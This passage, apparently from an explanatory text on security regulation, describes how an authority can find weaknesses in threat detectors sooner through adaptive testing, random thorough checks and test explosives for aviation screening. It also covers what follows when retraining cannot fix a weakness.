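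The authority can try to discover methods sooner. Adaptive testers may invent one before criminals do, and thorough checks of randomly chosen items can reveal what the detector missed where threats are common enough. For aviation, scientists can make and scan explosives that intelligence agencies expect terrorists to try. This work takes people, materials and time, and faster software does little to speed it up.

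Even after a weakness is discovered, the loop can only show that the detector fails. If retraining can't fix the weakness, the operator needs different equipment or another layer of security, and the authority has to decide whether the existing detector may stay in use in the meantime.
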